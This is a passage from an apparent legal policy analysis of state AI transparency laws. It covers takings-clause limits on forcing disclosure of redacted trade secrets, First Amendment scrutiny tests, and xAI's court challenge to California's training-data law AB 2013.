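| Developers publish older secrets in new documents | Moderate | They may have invested in reliance on the exemption |
| Developers restore text they redacted under the present law | High | They can no longer change the document or stay out of the market |
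| The state publishes filings it received in confidence | Highest | The statute protected them when the developer submitted them |

Lawmakers may be tempted to make developers restore text they redacted from old documents, because developers have to keep that text for five years. Such a requirement would have a weakness similar to the one Hattingh sees in AB 2013, which applies to models released since 2022. A company can't avoid the law's conditions by withdrawing from a market it entered years ago.

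A state that lost on the takings question could still require disclosure if it paid compensation. In the earlier example of a secret worth $5 million, California could publish the passage and owe the developer about that much. The disclosure might be worth the money if the passage explained how a dangerous model had passed its safety tests. Musser recommends letting companies claim compensation through arbitration, as the pesticide law did, so that a court has less reason to invalidate the whole statute. He adds that courts have sometimes excused governments from paying for emergency actions, and have allowed states more freedom to regulate property for public health.

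### What the First Amendment allows

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in their report for Newsom that the First Amendment limits compelled disclosure. A company can object on this ground even when the information isn't a trade secret and has no commercial value, and paying the company would not resolve the objection.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests.

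| Test | When it applies | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

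Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but usually survive the more lenient *Zauderer* test. Courts disagree about what counts as commercial speech, and some judges would apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

The disclosures required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act only partly resemble ordinary commercial disclosure. A transparency report describes a product that people can use, but a framework covers the whole company and mainly protects people who may never be its customers. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses "to opine on" harmful content. A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they require it to make judgements about catastrophic risk.

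The states' best answer is that developers write their own frameworks and need not adopt the government's views. When the Ninth Circuit blocked California's law on social media moderation, also in 2024, it accepted that a law might require companies to disclose their existing policies, but it objected to making them address politically fraught topics the state had chosen. Biological weapons are a less divisive subject than hate speech, although people dispute how likely an AI model is to help someone build one.

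The Oregon case also offers some support for the redaction note. PhRMA objected to its members having to explain their price increases, much as a developer might object to having to justify a redaction. The Ninth Circuit held that these explanations were commercial speech and upheld the requirement under *Central Hudson*, over Bea's dissent.

If a state narrowed the trade-secret exemption in its AI law, the law would compel more speech, and a developer could argue more strongly that it was more extensive than necessary. The state could reduce this risk by collecting the information and publishing it itself, as Oregon does. The Ninth Circuit noted that courts have repeatedly treated this method as narrowly tailored, because the company doesn't have to deliver the message. But to avoid a takings problem, the state would have to tell developers before collecting the information that it might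 publish it.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI is making both constitutional arguments against AB 2013 in court. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary of its training data the next day. xAI claims that complying more fully would destroy its trade secrets and compel it to speak, and that the law is too vague.

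On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued mostly in abstractions. It had admitted that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. A developer challenging a future law on safety documents would likewise have to identify its secret to a judge in specific terms. The redaction clause does not currently require it to identify the secret to anyone.

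xAI's speech claim did better. Bernal thought that AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech, since it helps people compare AI models, so he applied *Central Hudson*. But he could not yet tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a company must show that it will probably win to get an order blocking the law.

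xAI appealed. In a brief supporting California, LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology compares the required summary to an ingredient label and asks the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*. It points out that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The comparison helps xAI recall the cigarette case, but it also makes the summary look like the kind of product information that companies routinely have to print on packets.

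On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The takings claim probably poses little danger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act in their present form, because both let developers redact trade secrets. The speech claim could matter much more. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's new law, though two of California's supporters in the case expect xAI to lose. If the judges decide only that xAI failed to identify its trade secrets, they will not settle whether a state can make an AI developer publish an actual trade secret.
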